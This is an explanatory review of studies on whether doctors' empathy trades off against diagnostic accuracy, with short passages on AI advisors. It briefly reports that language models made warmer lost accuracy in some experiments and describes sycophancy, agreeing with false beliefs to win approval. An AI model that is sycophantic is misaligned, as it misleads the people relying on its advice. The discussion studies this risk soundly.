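# Do empathy and diagnostic accuracy trade off in doctors, and what does the answer predict for AI advisors?

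## What the question means and how empathy and accuracy are measured

Clinical empathy means understanding a patient's situation and feelings and communicating that understanding. Medical schools teach it, and patients rank it high among the things they want from a doctor. They also want the correct diagnosis, and doctors have argued for more than a century about whether empathy gets in the way of accurate diagnosis. The argument now extends to AI advisors, since developers can train them to sound kinder.

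Empathy and diagnostic accuracy do not seem to trade off across doctors. Kinder doctors do about as well as their colleagues on the measures researchers have used, and sometimes a little better. That finding does not apply to an advisor whom someone has deliberately made warmer, or one who gains from approval. Accuracy can fall in those cases, and it has fallen in some experiments on language models.

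### Understanding a feeling and sharing it

Most writers on clinical empathy divide it into cognitive and affective empathy. Stefanello (2021), in *Your pain is not mine*, a philosophical critique of clinical empathy, describes cognitive empathy as the capacity to understand another person's state of mind from that person's perspective. Affective empathy covers people's emotional responses to what others feel. A doctor uses cognitive empathy when she works out that a patient with chest pain is frightened because his brother died of a heart attack at the same age. If she grows anxious in the patient's company, she has affective empathy, even if she doesn't know about the brother.

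Warmth differs from empathy. It is how friendly and well-meaning a person or an AI system seems. A brusque doctor can understand a patient better than a friendly one does. Studies of doctors mostly measure empathy, while experiments on AI systems often vary warmth, so results from one may not apply to the other.

The old case for keeping feelings out of medicine concerns affective empathy. In an 1889 address reprinted in *Sir William Osler*, the Canadian physician William Osler told new medical graduates in Philadelphia that no quality is as important as imperturbability, meaning "coolness and presence of mind under all circumstances". He thought "a certain measure of insensibility" was necessary for calm judgment and for delicate operations. He also warned that patients quickly lose confidence in a doctor who looks flustered. But he wanted the graduates to acquire this composure without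 hardening their hearts, and asked them to show patients "an ever-tender charity".

By the 1950s and 1960s the professional ideal had become "detached concern", a commitment to the patient's good without emotional involvement. According to *Empathy in patient care*, a review of the debate by Guidi and Traversa (2021), doctors feared that if they identified too closely with patients they would lose the objectivity they thought they needed most for difficult diagnoses and invasive treatments. This ideal was compatible with cognitive empathy but not with affective empathy.

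The psychiatrist Jodi Halpern replied that detached doctors miss information. In Stefanello's summary of her argument, a doctor who resonates with a patient's mood can use that feeling to imagine the patient's particular experience, and patients tell such a doctor things they would otherwise have withheld. On this view, the fuller history makes the diagnosis more reliable. Halpern calls the doctor's attitude "engaged curiosity".

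Stefanello is not persuaded, because people empathize more readily with those who resemble them, and most patients don't resemble their doctor. Stefanello also cites nine experiments by Eyal and colleagues in which people tried to predict a partner's preferences and opinions. Telling them to take the partner's perspective did not make their predictions more accurate, and if anything made them worse. However, none of those experiments involved a diagnosis, and Halpern's doctor also asks questions and listens to the answers rather than only guessing.

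Osler and Halpern disagree less than they seem to, because Osler was mainly concerned with how a doctor weighs evidence under strain and Halpern with how a doctor gathers it. Emotional engagement could help a doctor gather evidence but make the doctor worse at weighing it. If so, the net effect would depend on the patient. Engagement would be more likely to help when a patient is ashamed to mention a history of heavy drinking than when an X-ray shows a broken hip.

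Some medical students make much the same distinction. Halawi and Khalaf (2026), in *Between scientific capital and emotional capital*, analysed a 2023 survey of 251 students in Sweden, 50 of whom had added written comments. The commenters generally doubted that empathy affects diagnostic accuracy in bodily illness, giving broken legs and hips as examples, but thought it mattered more in psychological conditions. One third-year student wrote that empathy "can be important in the diagnosis of psychological illnesses", but that in bodily illness it can matter only for choosing treatment. A fifth-year student thought that a doctor who needs to diagnose quickly has no time for empathy. Others disagreed. One said that a doctor who does not understand the person behind the disease may diagnose less well. Another worried that too much empathy towards a patient who does not want to hear something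 can lead to poorer diagnosis.

These comments are fairly thin evidence about what students believe. Students were asked which items on a new empathy questionnaire were unclear or irrelevant, so those with objections had the most reason to write. Halawi and Khalaf treat the comments as a source of hypotheses. The survey also found that 39.1% of students in years one to three scored high, while 25.5% in years four to six did. But it compared different students at one point in time, so it cannot show that training changed anyone. Some items are also about whether empathy contributes to accurate diagnosis, so a student who doubts that it does will score lower for that reason alone.

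### What counts as a correct diagnosis

Diagnostic accuracy is how often the diagnosis given matches the true or agreed correct one. Similarly, a 2015 report by a US Institute of Medicine committee counted a diagnosis as inaccurate if it didn't match what the patient had, according to the trade publication HealthLeaders. Accuracy is difficult to measure because the patient's true condition can be hard to determine.

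*The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes several difficulties. A disease may still be developing when the doctor sees the patient, so a diagnosis that later looks wrong may have been reasonable at the time. Reviewers who know how the case turned out judge the early signs in hindsight. A doctor who pursues every remote possibility will miss fewer diseases but will also diagnose some that did not need to be found. Reviewers often work from medical records that leave out much of what happened, and *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, a study of a tool for such reviews, notes that doctors reading records show consistently low agreement on whether an error occurred. Researchers have not settled on one definition of error either, and *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, a 2025 review, says this makes error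 rates hard to compare across studies.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using cases whose correct diagnosis they set in advance. A vignette is a written case that a clinician has to diagnose, and a standardized patient is an actor who presents the same case to every clinician. In an "unannounced" visit, the clinician does not know that the patient is an actor. Vignettes and standardized patients are both somewhat less realistic than ordinary visits. A vignette in particular gives the doctor the patient's history, so it leaves out history-taking, the step at which Halpern expects empathy to help.

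*Assessment of a Simulated Case-Based Measurement of Physician Diagnostic Performance* (2019) points out that teachers typically infer a trainee's diagnostic ability from general impressions of the trainee at work, so medical training may not include any measurement of accuracy. These impressions are open to the halo effect, in which one good impression tends to raise a rater's scores on unrelated qualities. A supervisor who likes the way a student talks to patients may also credit that student with sharper reasoning. Ratings of empathy and "competence" will then correlate whether or not the student diagnoses well.

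Large studies often measure technical quality instead of accuracy. Technical quality is how closely care follows evidence-based recommendations, such as offering bowel-cancer screening at the right age, regardless of what the patient thinks of the care. It is easier to count than accuracy, but it can miss diagnostic errors because a doctor can follow the guidelines for a disease the patient does not have.

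### Who rates the empathy

In the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, the most widely used empathy questionnaire in medical education, doctors and students rate themselves on 20 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Half the statements are negatively worded and scored in reverse, and totals run from 20 to 140. Hojat, DeSantis and colleagues (2018), in *The Jefferson Scale of Empathy*, define empathy in patient care as a predominantly cognitive attribute that involves understanding the patient's pain and suffering, being able to communicate that understanding, and intending to help. They classify a mainly emotional reaction as sympathy.

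Hojat and colleagues gave the scale to 6,009 first-year students at US colleges of osteopathic medicine. Before the students had learned much medicine, their average score was already 116.5, or nearly 6 out of 7 per statement, which leaves limited room for higher scores. The researchers acknowledge that respondents can tell which answer looks good for most of the statements, and they included a separate set of questions to detect people who were trying to make a good impression. The first page of the online survey also showed a clinician holding an elderly patient's hand, which probably encouraged favorable answers. The scale measures a person's own orientation towards empathy, not whether their patients notice it.

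With other instruments, patients rate the doctor's empathy. The Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure has ten items, each scored from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses*, a study of CARE's validity, defines this empathy as the ability to understand the patient's situation and feelings, to communicate that understanding and check it, and to act on it helpfully. *Determinants of patient enablement at primary health care centres in central Ethiopia* lists the items, which include putting the patient at ease, letting the patient tell the story, listening, explaining things and having a positive outlook. A doctor could score well on all of these and still make the wrong diagnosis.

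The CAHPS surveys, a family of US questionnaires, cover a broader range of care. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) runs the programme, and its *What Is Patient Experience?* distinguishes patient experience from patient satisfaction, which people often confuse. Experience is the patient's report of whether, or how often, something happened, such as a clear explanation. Satisfaction depends on whether the care met the patient's expectations, and researchers usually measure it with an overall rating of the care or the clinician. Two patients who receive the same explanation can report the same experience but different satisfaction because one expected more.

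In practice, patient surveys collect both reports of specific behavior and overall ratings. AHRQ's *CAHPS Clinician and Group Survey 3.0 Measures* lists questions on whether the provider explained things understandably, listened carefully, showed respect and spent enough time, along with one overall rating of the provider. It lists no question on whether the diagnosis was correct. Most patients have no way of knowing this, so the omission is sensible, but a high score therefore doesn't show that a doctor diagnoses accurately.

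### When doctors and patients disagree

If self-ratings and patient ratings measured the same quality, doctors who think they are empathic would have patients who agree. *Patient perceptions of physician empathy, satisfaction with physician, interpersonal trust, and compliance* (Hojat, Louis and colleagues, 2010) includes the data needed to check this. The researchers mailed a survey to 2,633 patients of 29 family doctors at Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia, and 535 sent back usable answers. Patients rated their doctor on five statements, such as "My doctor is an understanding doctor", giving a total score from 5 to 35. The doctors had already filled in the Jefferson Scale for another project, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by those scores.

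Patients gave the high self-raters an average of 30.1, the middle group 30.0 and the low group 28.8. These averages follow the order of the doctors' self-ratings, but chance could easily produce differences of this size (p = .27). The gap between the high and low groups is about a sixth of the standard deviation among individual patients. The test also counted every patient as a separate observation, although each group had only about ten doctors, which if anything overstates the evidence for a difference. But only 20% of patients replied, and those who like their doctor are more likely to reply, so the survey may have missed some unhappy patients whose ratings would have made the differences between groups larger.

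*Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments* (Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues, 2018) found a similar result in a larger set of doctors. It compared the self-ratings of 51 Brazilian doctors with ratings from 945 of their patients. The doctors' total Jefferson scores correlated .23 with the five-statement patient scale and .01 with CARE, and neither correlation was statistically significant. The part of the Jefferson Scale on taking the patient's perspective did correlate with the five-statement scale, at .30. *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients' assessments of physicians-in-training empathy*, a later Brazilian study of 86 trainees and 566 patients, also found no correlation between the total scores.

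The title of Bernardo and colleagues' paper is a little stronger than its data justify. With 51 doctors, a correlation has to reach about .28 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest real relation. Hojat and colleagues mention two earlier studies of residents, which found correlations of .24 among 27 doctors and .48 among 36. The second was significant. A doctor's self-rating probably carries some information about what patients perceive, but it is not a substitute for asking them.

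Patients' ratings also have problems. The two patient scales in the study by Bernardo and colleagues correlated only .56, though both are meant to measure a doctor's empathy. Patients in the private clinic also gave higher scores than patients in the public one (43.5 against 38.2 on CARE), and it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the doctors and how much to the surroundings.

The more serious problem is that patients may not separate empathy from everything else they like about a doctor. In the Philadelphia survey, empathy ratings correlated .93 with overall satisfaction, so a study that reports patient-rated empathy may in effect be reporting satisfaction. The same survey found that patients over 50 who remembered their doctor recommending a colonoscopy rated that doctor's empathy at 30.8, compared with 24.7 among those who did not. Hojat and colleagues suggest that patients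 take preventive advice as a sign that the doctor cares. That may well be right, but it could also be that empathic doctors recommend more screening, or that patients who like their doctor remember the advice better. A single questionnaire cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Three questions that need different evidence

The question "Do empathy and accuracy trade off?" can mean at least three things. One is whether more empathetic doctors are better diagnosticians. Researchers test this by scoring a group of doctors on both qualities and looking for a correlation. Much of the human evidence comes from studies of this kind.

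The question can also be whether a doctor's accuracy rises, falls or stays the same when a hospital teaches that doctor to be warmer. Answering it requires an experiment, or at least observations of the same doctor behaving more and less warmly, because a comparison between doctors cannot settle it.

The question can also be about what happens when doctors are rewarded for approval. US hospitals already work under a version of this. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, surveys recently discharged patients. The results make up 25% of the performance score behind a portion of hospital payments, according to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024). The survey's share of the score is based on the percentage of patients who chose the most positive response (CMS, *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP*, 2024). Better listening can earn those responses, but so can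 prescribing the antibiotic a patient came in for, whether or not it is needed. AI researchers call the second approach sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, especially by agreeing with a false belief.

The first two questions can have opposite answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a skilled doctor gets 80% of diagnoses right when reserved and 78% when warm, perhaps because friendlier conversation takes some attention away from the symptoms. A weaker doctor gets 60% right when reserved and 58% when warm. Warmth lowers each doctor's accuracy by two percentage points. Suppose also that the skilled doctor is usually warm, the weaker one is usually reserved, and each sees 100 patients.

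| Invented figures | Correct when reserved | Correct when warm | Warm consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled doctor | 80% | 78% | 90 of 100 |
| Weaker doctor | 60% | 58% | 10 of 100 |
| Both together | 62% | 76% | 100 of 200 |

Across all 200 consultations, the warm ones ended in a correct diagnosis 76% of the time and the reserved ones 62%. The warmer doctor is also right more often overall, in about 78% of cases compared with about 60% for the other doctor. Both comparisons are correct, but neither is a reason to expect better diagnoses from warmer behaviour. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because skill and warmth happen to go together, which could have many causes. Experience might bring both, or a good medical school might teach both. With other numbers, warmth could help every doctor even though the warmest doctors are the least accurate.

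The distinction matters a lot for AI because developers can change an advisor's manner. They can fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning for warmth resembles asking the skilled doctor in the table to be warmer, so the two-point loss predicts the result, and the 18-point gap between the two doctors is irrelevant. Training a model on its users' approval is closer to the hospital payments, except that the approval shapes the advisor directly.

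## Empathy ratings compared with exam results and clinical skill

Medical schools and licensing bodies test both students' manner and their knowledge, so they have scores for both on the same people. But they rarely score diagnosis separately. Written exams mostly test knowledge, clinical exams combine diagnosis with history-taking and physical examination, and supervisors rate what they happen to see on the ward.

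### Faculty ratings and written exams

In a 2002 study, Hojat and colleagues gave the Jefferson Scale of Empathy to 371 third-year medical students. Students who scored higher got better ratings of clinical competence from the faculty supervising them in six core clerkships, the periods of hospital work in the main specialties. But they did no better or worse on objective exams, including the admission test for medical school and the first two steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination.

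Other researchers have mostly found the same. Chen, Xuan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 38 studies, including this one, in *The impact of empathy on medical students*. Four of the others, from the UK, South Korea, Pakistan and Iran, compared empathy questionnaire scores with academic results, and none found a significant relationship. Empathy was associated with clinical competence, but mainly with communication. In a US study of 590 students, for example, Jefferson scores predicted the communication score in a practical exam but not the overall score.

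The faculty in the 2002 study may have noticed a real strength that written exams miss. A student who listens well may take a fuller history, as Halpern would expect, and a multiple-choice question can't test that. Or the students' kindness may have raised their ratings through a halo effect.

### How a halo effect produces agreement

In an invented example, 70% of the variation in a supervisor's ratings of diagnostic skill comes from real differences in skill, and 30% from how much the supervisor likes each student. The same split holds for the supervisor's ratings of empathy. Even if real skill and real empathy are unrelated, the two sets of ratings will correlate .30, because liking affects both.

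If the real correlation is *r*, the correlation between the ratings will be .7*r* + .3. A real trade-off of −.30 would therefore appear as +.09, as if empathy and skill went slightly together. So a positive correlation between two ratings from the same person is weak evidence against a trade-off.

The students in the 2002 study rated their own empathy, so no single person scored both empathy and competence. Supervisors could still have favored students who behaved kindly. A second rater would correct for one supervisor's personal preferences, but a manner that pleases most people will probably please the second rater too. Removing this bias completely requires someone to score competence without seeing how the student behaves.

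### Clinical exams with one rater or several

*Assessment of Empathy in a Standardized-Patient Examination* (Colliver, 1998) analysed an exam in which 1,048 fourth-year students from eight New York medical schools each saw seven standardized patients, played by actors. Each actor recorded whether the student had been "empathic". On average, the actors rated 79% of students empathic, with a range of 59% to 98% across cases. Students rated empathic in fewer than half of their cases did worse at history-taking and physical examination.

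Only 90 students, or 9%, fell into that low group, so the result doesn't show that skill keeps rising with empathy among everyone else. Actors in these exams usually also record which questions the student asked and which examination steps the student carried out. If the actors did so here, the same person scored both empathy and clinical skill.

Ogle, Bushnell and Caputi (2013), in *Empathy is related to clinical competence in medical care*, had an independent observer rate the empathy of 57 students during a practical exam. Students rated high in empathy averaged 190 points for clinical competence, compared with 166 for those rated low, a large difference of about 1.8 standard deviations. The students' self-reported Jefferson scores had no significant relationship with their competence.

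The observer watched the same consultations that were used to mark the students' competence. A student who had a good ten-minute consultation would look better to everyone in the room, so the two scores overlap even with separate raters. Ogle and colleagues conclude that training students to express empathy could make them "appear to be more clinically competent" to examiners and patients, and they worry that students will learn to fake empathy.

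Wright, McKendree and colleagues (2014) separated the raters more thoroughly in *Examiner and simulated patient ratings of empathy*, a study of 133 final-year students at Hull York Medical School in England. In four short exam stations, which included explaining a cancer diagnosis and assessing suicide risk, an examiner and an actor independently rated each student's empathy from 1 to 5. In a second set of stations, different examiners watched the same students with four real patients for 30 minutes each and gave penalty points for weaknesses in gathering information, physical examination, problem solving, management and the relationship with the patient.

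Students with higher empathy ratings received fewer penalty points from these other examiners. The correlation was −.38, or −.29 without one student who did extremely badly. In the four short stations, where one examiner scored both empathy and performance, the correlation was −.54. Some of that difference is probably a halo effect, with the examiner's overall impression of a student influencing both scores. But those stations tested communication, so a closer link with empathy would be expected there anyway.

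Wright and colleagues also looked at two practical-skills stations, inserting a cannula and completing a prescribing chart. Empathy ratings had almost no correlation with penalty points there (.07). The researchers argue that if a high empathy rating were just a proxy for being a good student, it would have predicted these scores too. That's reasonable, but two seven-minute stations can't measure ability very precisely. In the exam with real patients, examiners also judged the relationship with the patient as one of five areas. Wright and colleagues give no separate correlation for problem solving, the area closest to diagnosis.

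*Relationships among subcomponents of the USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Examination* (2006) covers people who took the clinical part of the US medical licensing exam for the first time, during that part's first year. Actors scored candidates on communication and data gathering (the questions they asked and the physical examination). Physicians graded each candidate's written note of findings and possible diagnoses. Communication scores correlated moderately with data gathering scores but only weakly with note scores, even after correction for measurement error.

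A halo effect would produce this pattern. Good communicators may also get more information out of patients, but then their note scores should have benefited more, since data gathering and note scores correlated highly. Communication scores also correlated only weakly with scores on the written licensing exams.

### Communication and knowledge in Canadian doctors

The most informative figures come from Canada, where new doctors take written and clinical exams. Tamblyn et al. (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, studied all 3,424 doctors who took the clinical exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practice in Ontario or Quebec. The written exam had about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 short cases on the decisions where mistakes do the most harm. The clinical exam had 20 cases with standardized patients. Examiners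 assessed communication in only three or four of these cases, and marked candidates down for being condescending, being judgmental, or ignoring the patient's responses.

Communication scores correlated .10 with the multiple-choice score, .17 with the score for clinical decisions and .14 with the written exam as a whole. All three are small, but with this many doctors none is likely to be due to chance. Three or four cases are too few to measure communication well, so the real relationships are probably somewhat stronger. Tamblyn and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. This raises the correlation with the whole written exam from .14 to .23. They report a corrected correlation of .43 for clinical decisions, but their formula and average reliabilities give .33.

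They then followed the doctors until 2005 and counted the complaints that medical regulators upheld after an investigation. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 such complaints per 100 years of practice, and those in the top quarter had 2.51. Adjusted for sex, specialty, province and country of training, the bottom quarter's rate was 52% higher. Low scores for clinical decisions also predicted complaints, and each score was predictive independently of the other.

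However, complaints are a poor guide to accuracy. Regulators can only investigate when a patient writes to them, and patients may forgive a mistake by a doctor they like. Once Tamblyn and colleagues adjusted for the decision score, communication no longer significantly predicted complaints about the quality of care (relative rate 1.30, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.75), but it still predicted complaints about communication.

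*The Quebec-Ontario Follow-up Study* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2009), a later report on the same doctors, used Quebec billing data to compare their exam scores with the technical quality of their care. When doctors scored two standard deviations higher on communication, their female patients aged 50 to 69 were 28% more likely to have a screening mammogram. Their patients who had stayed on a new blood-pressure drug for two months were also 20% less likely to stop taking it over the next four. Both outcomes depend partly on persuading the patient, so it makes sense that communication helps.

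One result went the other way. Among male doctors, a communication score two standard deviations higher was associated with 30% more antibiotic prescribing for viral infections, against which antibiotics don't work. Agreeable doctors giving in to patients seems a doubtful explanation, because the increase was larger for higher multiple-choice scores (59%), and communication scores made no difference among female doctors. Tamblyn and colleagues tested seven exam scores against a dozen outcomes and warn that some results will be significant by chance. This may be one of them, or it may reflect something else about the male doctors' practices.

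### Exam scores, supervisors' ratings and deaths

US residency programs rate their trainees twice a year on "milestones" in six areas, including medical knowledge, patient care, professionalism and communication. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, compared these ratings and certification exam scores with patient outcomes. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialize in treating inpatients, through 455,120 hospitalizations of Medicare patients between 2017 and 2019. They compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for patients' characteristics and doctors' experience.

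Within seven days, 3.5% of patients died. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the exam had 8.0% lower seven-day mortality, in relative terms, than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). This amounts to about three fewer deaths per 1,000 hospitalizations. Readmissions within seven days were 9.3% lower. By 30 days, the relative difference in mortality had shrunk to 3.5%, and readmissions did not differ significantly.

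The milestone ratings predicted none of these outcomes. Patients of doctors with a high overall rating had 2.7% higher seven-day mortality than patients of doctors with a low one, but the confidence interval runs from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher. Gray and colleagues tested the overall rating, which averages all the areas, and the knowledge rating. They reported no separate result for communication, so we don't know from this study whether patients of doctors with better communication ratings died more or less often.

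The most revealing result is that supervisors' knowledge ratings didn't predict deaths, even though exam scores did and the exam tests roughly what the supervisors were trying to judge. This suggests that supervisors' ratings are weak measures, so the study doesn't show that warmth is useless. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) quotes Gray's similar view that a good standardized exam can be more informative than evaluators' subjective judgments. ABIM runs the exam and employs Gray, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

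High scorers may also differ from low scorers in ways other than knowledge. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a blog post on an earlier study of licensing scores and mortality in Pennsylvania, points out that residency programs select on exam scores. A slightly higher score can therefore lead to better training and a better job, which may be what helps the patients. Comparing doctors within one hospital removes some of these differences, but not differences in where they trained.

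Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the Pennsylvania data on 150,907 patients and 1,744 doctors. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital. In the same model, patients of doctors who had graduated abroad had 17% lower odds of death, so differences between doctors that the exam doesn't capture may matter at least as much. Still, two large datasets show an association in the same direction, and it would be surprising if medical knowledge made no difference to patients.

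Supervisors can apparently predict, to a modest degree, which trainees patients will like. Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025), in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, linked the communication ratings of 1,349 doctors to 87,885 patient surveys from their first year of practice. Doctors with higher ratings received the most favorable overall score from 83.2% of patients, compared with 79.7% for those with lower ratings. It is less clear whether supervisors can predict which trainees will have better clinical results, and the studies of surgeons that Chen, Mylod and colleagues review disagree.

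### How large a trade-off these studies could have missed

A study that finds no trade-off may have been too small to detect one. The table gives the smallest correlation, positive or negative, that a study of each size would detect four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. The last column converts this into diagnostic accuracy, assuming that doctors' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and, generously, that the competence score tracks accuracy perfectly.

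| Study | People | Scores compared | Smallest correlation usually detected | Accuracy gap between the warmer and cooler halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogle and colleagues | 57 | Observed empathy and practical exam | .36 | 5.8 points |
| Wright and colleagues | 133 | Rated empathy and other examiners' marks | .24 | 3.8 points |
| Hojat and colleagues, 2002 | 371 | Self-rated empathy and written exams | .15 | 2.3 points |
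| Tamblyn and colleagues | 3,424 | Examined communication and written exam | .05 | 0.8 points |

Measurement error makes a trade-off harder to detect. In the Canadian data, a true correlation would have to be about .08 to show up as .05, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 points. The problem is more serious for the 2002 study because self-ratings are such a poor measure of the empathy that patients notice. If self-ratings and noticeable empathy correlate at .20, a real trade-off of −.50 between noticeable empathy and knowledge could appear as only −.10, and 371 students would be too few to detect it reliably.

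The Canadian study is therefore much stronger evidence against a trade-off than the better-known study of 371 students. It included enough doctors to detect even a small negative correlation, but the correlation was positive. Fluency could explain part of this, since doctors who struggle with the language of the exam may lose marks for both communication and knowledge, and Tamblyn and colleagues had no data on language. Selection probably makes the correlation among doctors less positive, because people who are weak in both qualities are less likely to become doctors.

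But candidates sit a written exam with no patient in the room. If being kind takes attention away from the symptoms during a consultation, a warm doctor could do well on the exam and still miss the diagnosis.

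## Diagnosis and communication observed by actors posing as patients

Covert visits by actors come closest to a direct test, because the doctor sees a patient in person and researchers can still check the diagnosis. The actor describes a scripted case and answers the doctor's questions as someone with that disease would, usually with a hidden recorder running. Using scripted cases means that no doctor does badly just because her patients are harder to diagnose. In some experiments the actors also request a particular drug or test, but mostly they just describe their symptoms.

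It also matters that the doctor doesn't know about the test. Weiner (2021), in *Contextualizing care*, describes residents who took a course on asking about patients' circumstances. In a simulation laboratory, where they knew they were being observed, they did better with standardized patients than untrained colleagues did. But when real patients secretly recorded their consultations, the trained residents did no better. Clinical exams, including the Canadian one, test only how doctors behave in front of an examiner.

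Actors can't fake a rash or a broken hip, and doctors sometimes realize they aren't real patients. Epstein, Franks and colleagues, in *Patient-Centered Communication and Diagnostic Testing*, sent two actors to each of 100 primary care doctors around Rochester, New York, in 2000 and 2001. When the researchers faxed the doctors two days after each visit, the doctors could identify the actor 40% of the time. This was usually because the practice wasn't accepting new patients, so any newcomer looked suspicious, or because the staff had told the doctor, and rarely because of bad acting.

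Two visits are also too few to show reliably how a doctor communicates. In Rochester, scores from a doctor's two visits correlated at only .39. Fiscella, Franks and colleagues (2007), in *Ratings of Physician Communication by Real and Standardized Patients*, had about 49 real patients of each of these doctors fill in the same questionnaire as the actors. The real patients gave an average of 22.0 out of 25 and the actors 17.2, and the two groups ranked the doctors quite differently (a correlation of .28). More than half of the real patients had been with their doctor for over five years, while the actors were strangers who had each visited at least 25 doctors' offices. Covert visits therefore show how doctors treat new patients, so a doctor who takes time to warm to people will score badly.

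### Communication and diagnosis in 492 visits in Xi'an

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *The Association Between Patient-Centered Communication and Primary Care Quality in Urban China*, measured both communication and diagnosis in covert visits. In the summers of 2017 and 2018, 12 actors made 492 visits to 63 community health centers in Xi'an, a city of 8.8 million people in northwest China. A companion paper, *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care between Public and Private Providers* (2021), describes the two cases. The first was a 50-year-old with unstable angina, which can lead to a heart attack, whose chest pain felt like something heavy pressing down. The second was a 40-year-old with asthma whose breathing trouble had become terrible the night before.

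Doctors spent about six minutes with each actor and gave a correct diagnosis in 217 visits, or 44%. They recognized angina in 62% of visits and asthma in only 26%. The marking was fairly lenient, since "coronary heart disease" counted as correct for angina. Some doctors blamed the chest pain on neuralgia, the neck or the menopause. Only 24% of visits led to correct treatment.

Su and colleagues scored each visit for patient-centered communication, with a maximum of 84 and an average of 23. They adjusted for the doctor's age and sex, the health center, the disease and the actor, among other things. Visits with higher scores more often ended with a correct diagnosis and correct treatment, so there is no sign of a trade-off here. But a visit that scored one standard deviation (about six points) above average had 0.19 more unnecessary drugs than the average of 0.45, and cost about 9 yuan more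 than the average of 35.

Su and colleagues write that better communication "increased the correct diagnosis by 10 percentage points". The figure comes from a logistic regression, and the results table gives it as a coefficient of 0.10. This coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of incorrect ones. It can't be a gain of 10 percentage points for each point on the scale, because diagnoses in visits scoring six points above average would then be correct more than 100% of the time.

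One more point of communication corresponds to a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in the probability of a correct diagnosis, from 44.1% to 46.6%. The 217 correct and 275 incorrect diagnoses give odds of 0.789. Multiplying these by *e*^0.10, or 1.105, gives odds of 0.872, which is a probability of 0.872 ÷ 1.872, or 46.6%. A quicker approximation, 0.44 × 0.56 × 0.10 = 0.025, gives the same increase.

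The table does the same for each part of the score. The last column shows the gain for a visit one standard deviation above average on that part.

| Part of the score | What earned points | Coefficient | Gain in correct diagnoses per point | Gain per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring disease and illness (64 points) | Recommended questions and examinations; whether the actor felt free to talk | 0.07 | 1.7 points | 7 points |
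| Understanding the whole person (3 points) | Family address, family history and employment | 0.12, not significant | 3.0 points | 2 points |
| Finding common ground (17 points) | Whether the actor agreed with the doctor, got full explanations and liked the doctor, and whether they discussed the patient's role | 0.24 | 6.0 points | 21 points |
| Whole score (84 points) | All of the above | 0.10 | 2.5 points | 15 points |

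The association is still large after this correction. Taken at face value, it implies that a visit one standard deviation above average would have a 60% chance of a correct diagnosis, compared with 44% for an average visit. It would be surprising if a doctor's manner alone made that much difference.

### What earned a doctor a high score

Up to 59 of the score's 84 points were for asking the recommended questions and carrying out the recommended examinations, such as an electrocardiogram for chest pain, rather than for manner. Doctors need to do these things to make the diagnosis, so a doctor who asks the right questions about the pain earns points for communication and is more likely to recognize angina, even if her manner is cold. The examinations also explain part of the higher cost, since the bill includes the electrocardiogram.

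The "common ground" part is closer to warmth, and it has the strongest association with correct diagnosis. But the actors scored it from their own opinions in a survey after the visit, when they had already heard the diagnosis. Medical experts had explained the case scenarios to them during training, so they may well have known the right answer. An actor who knew he was playing a man with angina but was told he had neuralgia would probably have disagreed with the doctor. The doctor would then have lost communication points because the diagnosis was wrong.

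Su and colleagues adjusted for the actor, which removes differences between generous and strict actors, but the same actor can still react differently to right and wrong diagnoses. A doctor who has recognized the disease will also find it easier to explain.

The "whole person" part mostly avoids these problems, and it had no clear relationship with diagnosis. But it is worth only three points, and the estimate is imprecise. Each additional point was associated with anything from about 5 percentage points fewer correct diagnoses to 11 more (95% confidence interval).

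Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of provider-patient communication skills on primary healthcare quality*, dealt with some of these problems in a study of 504 covert visits to rural clinics in three Chinese provinces. They scored communication from recordings of the visits with a yes-or-no checklist, so it didn't matter whether the actor liked the doctor. They also tested the doctors on written vignettes of the same diseases and adjusted for their scores. Better communicators still gave better care, measured by recommended steps completed, correct diagnosis and correct treatment. The link was stronger among doctors with less clinical knowledge.

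This is better evidence than the Xi'an study that good communication goes with good care, because it is harder to explain by some doctors knowing more than others. However, 10 of the 24 communication points were for eliciting information, so the communication score still partly measures ordinary diagnostic work.

The same doctors reached the correct diagnosis 61% of the time on written vignettes but only 42.5% of the time with an actor, so a written exam can overstate how well doctors diagnose in person. Something other than knowledge caused the gap. It could have been poor communication, but it could also have been haste or lack of effort, since the visits lasted only 3.2 minutes on average.

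### How empathy could lead to a better diagnosis

Halpern's idea is that patients tell an empathetic doctor more. This involves the patient hinting at something, the doctor noticing and letting the patient go on, and the patient revealing a fact that the doctor then uses. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

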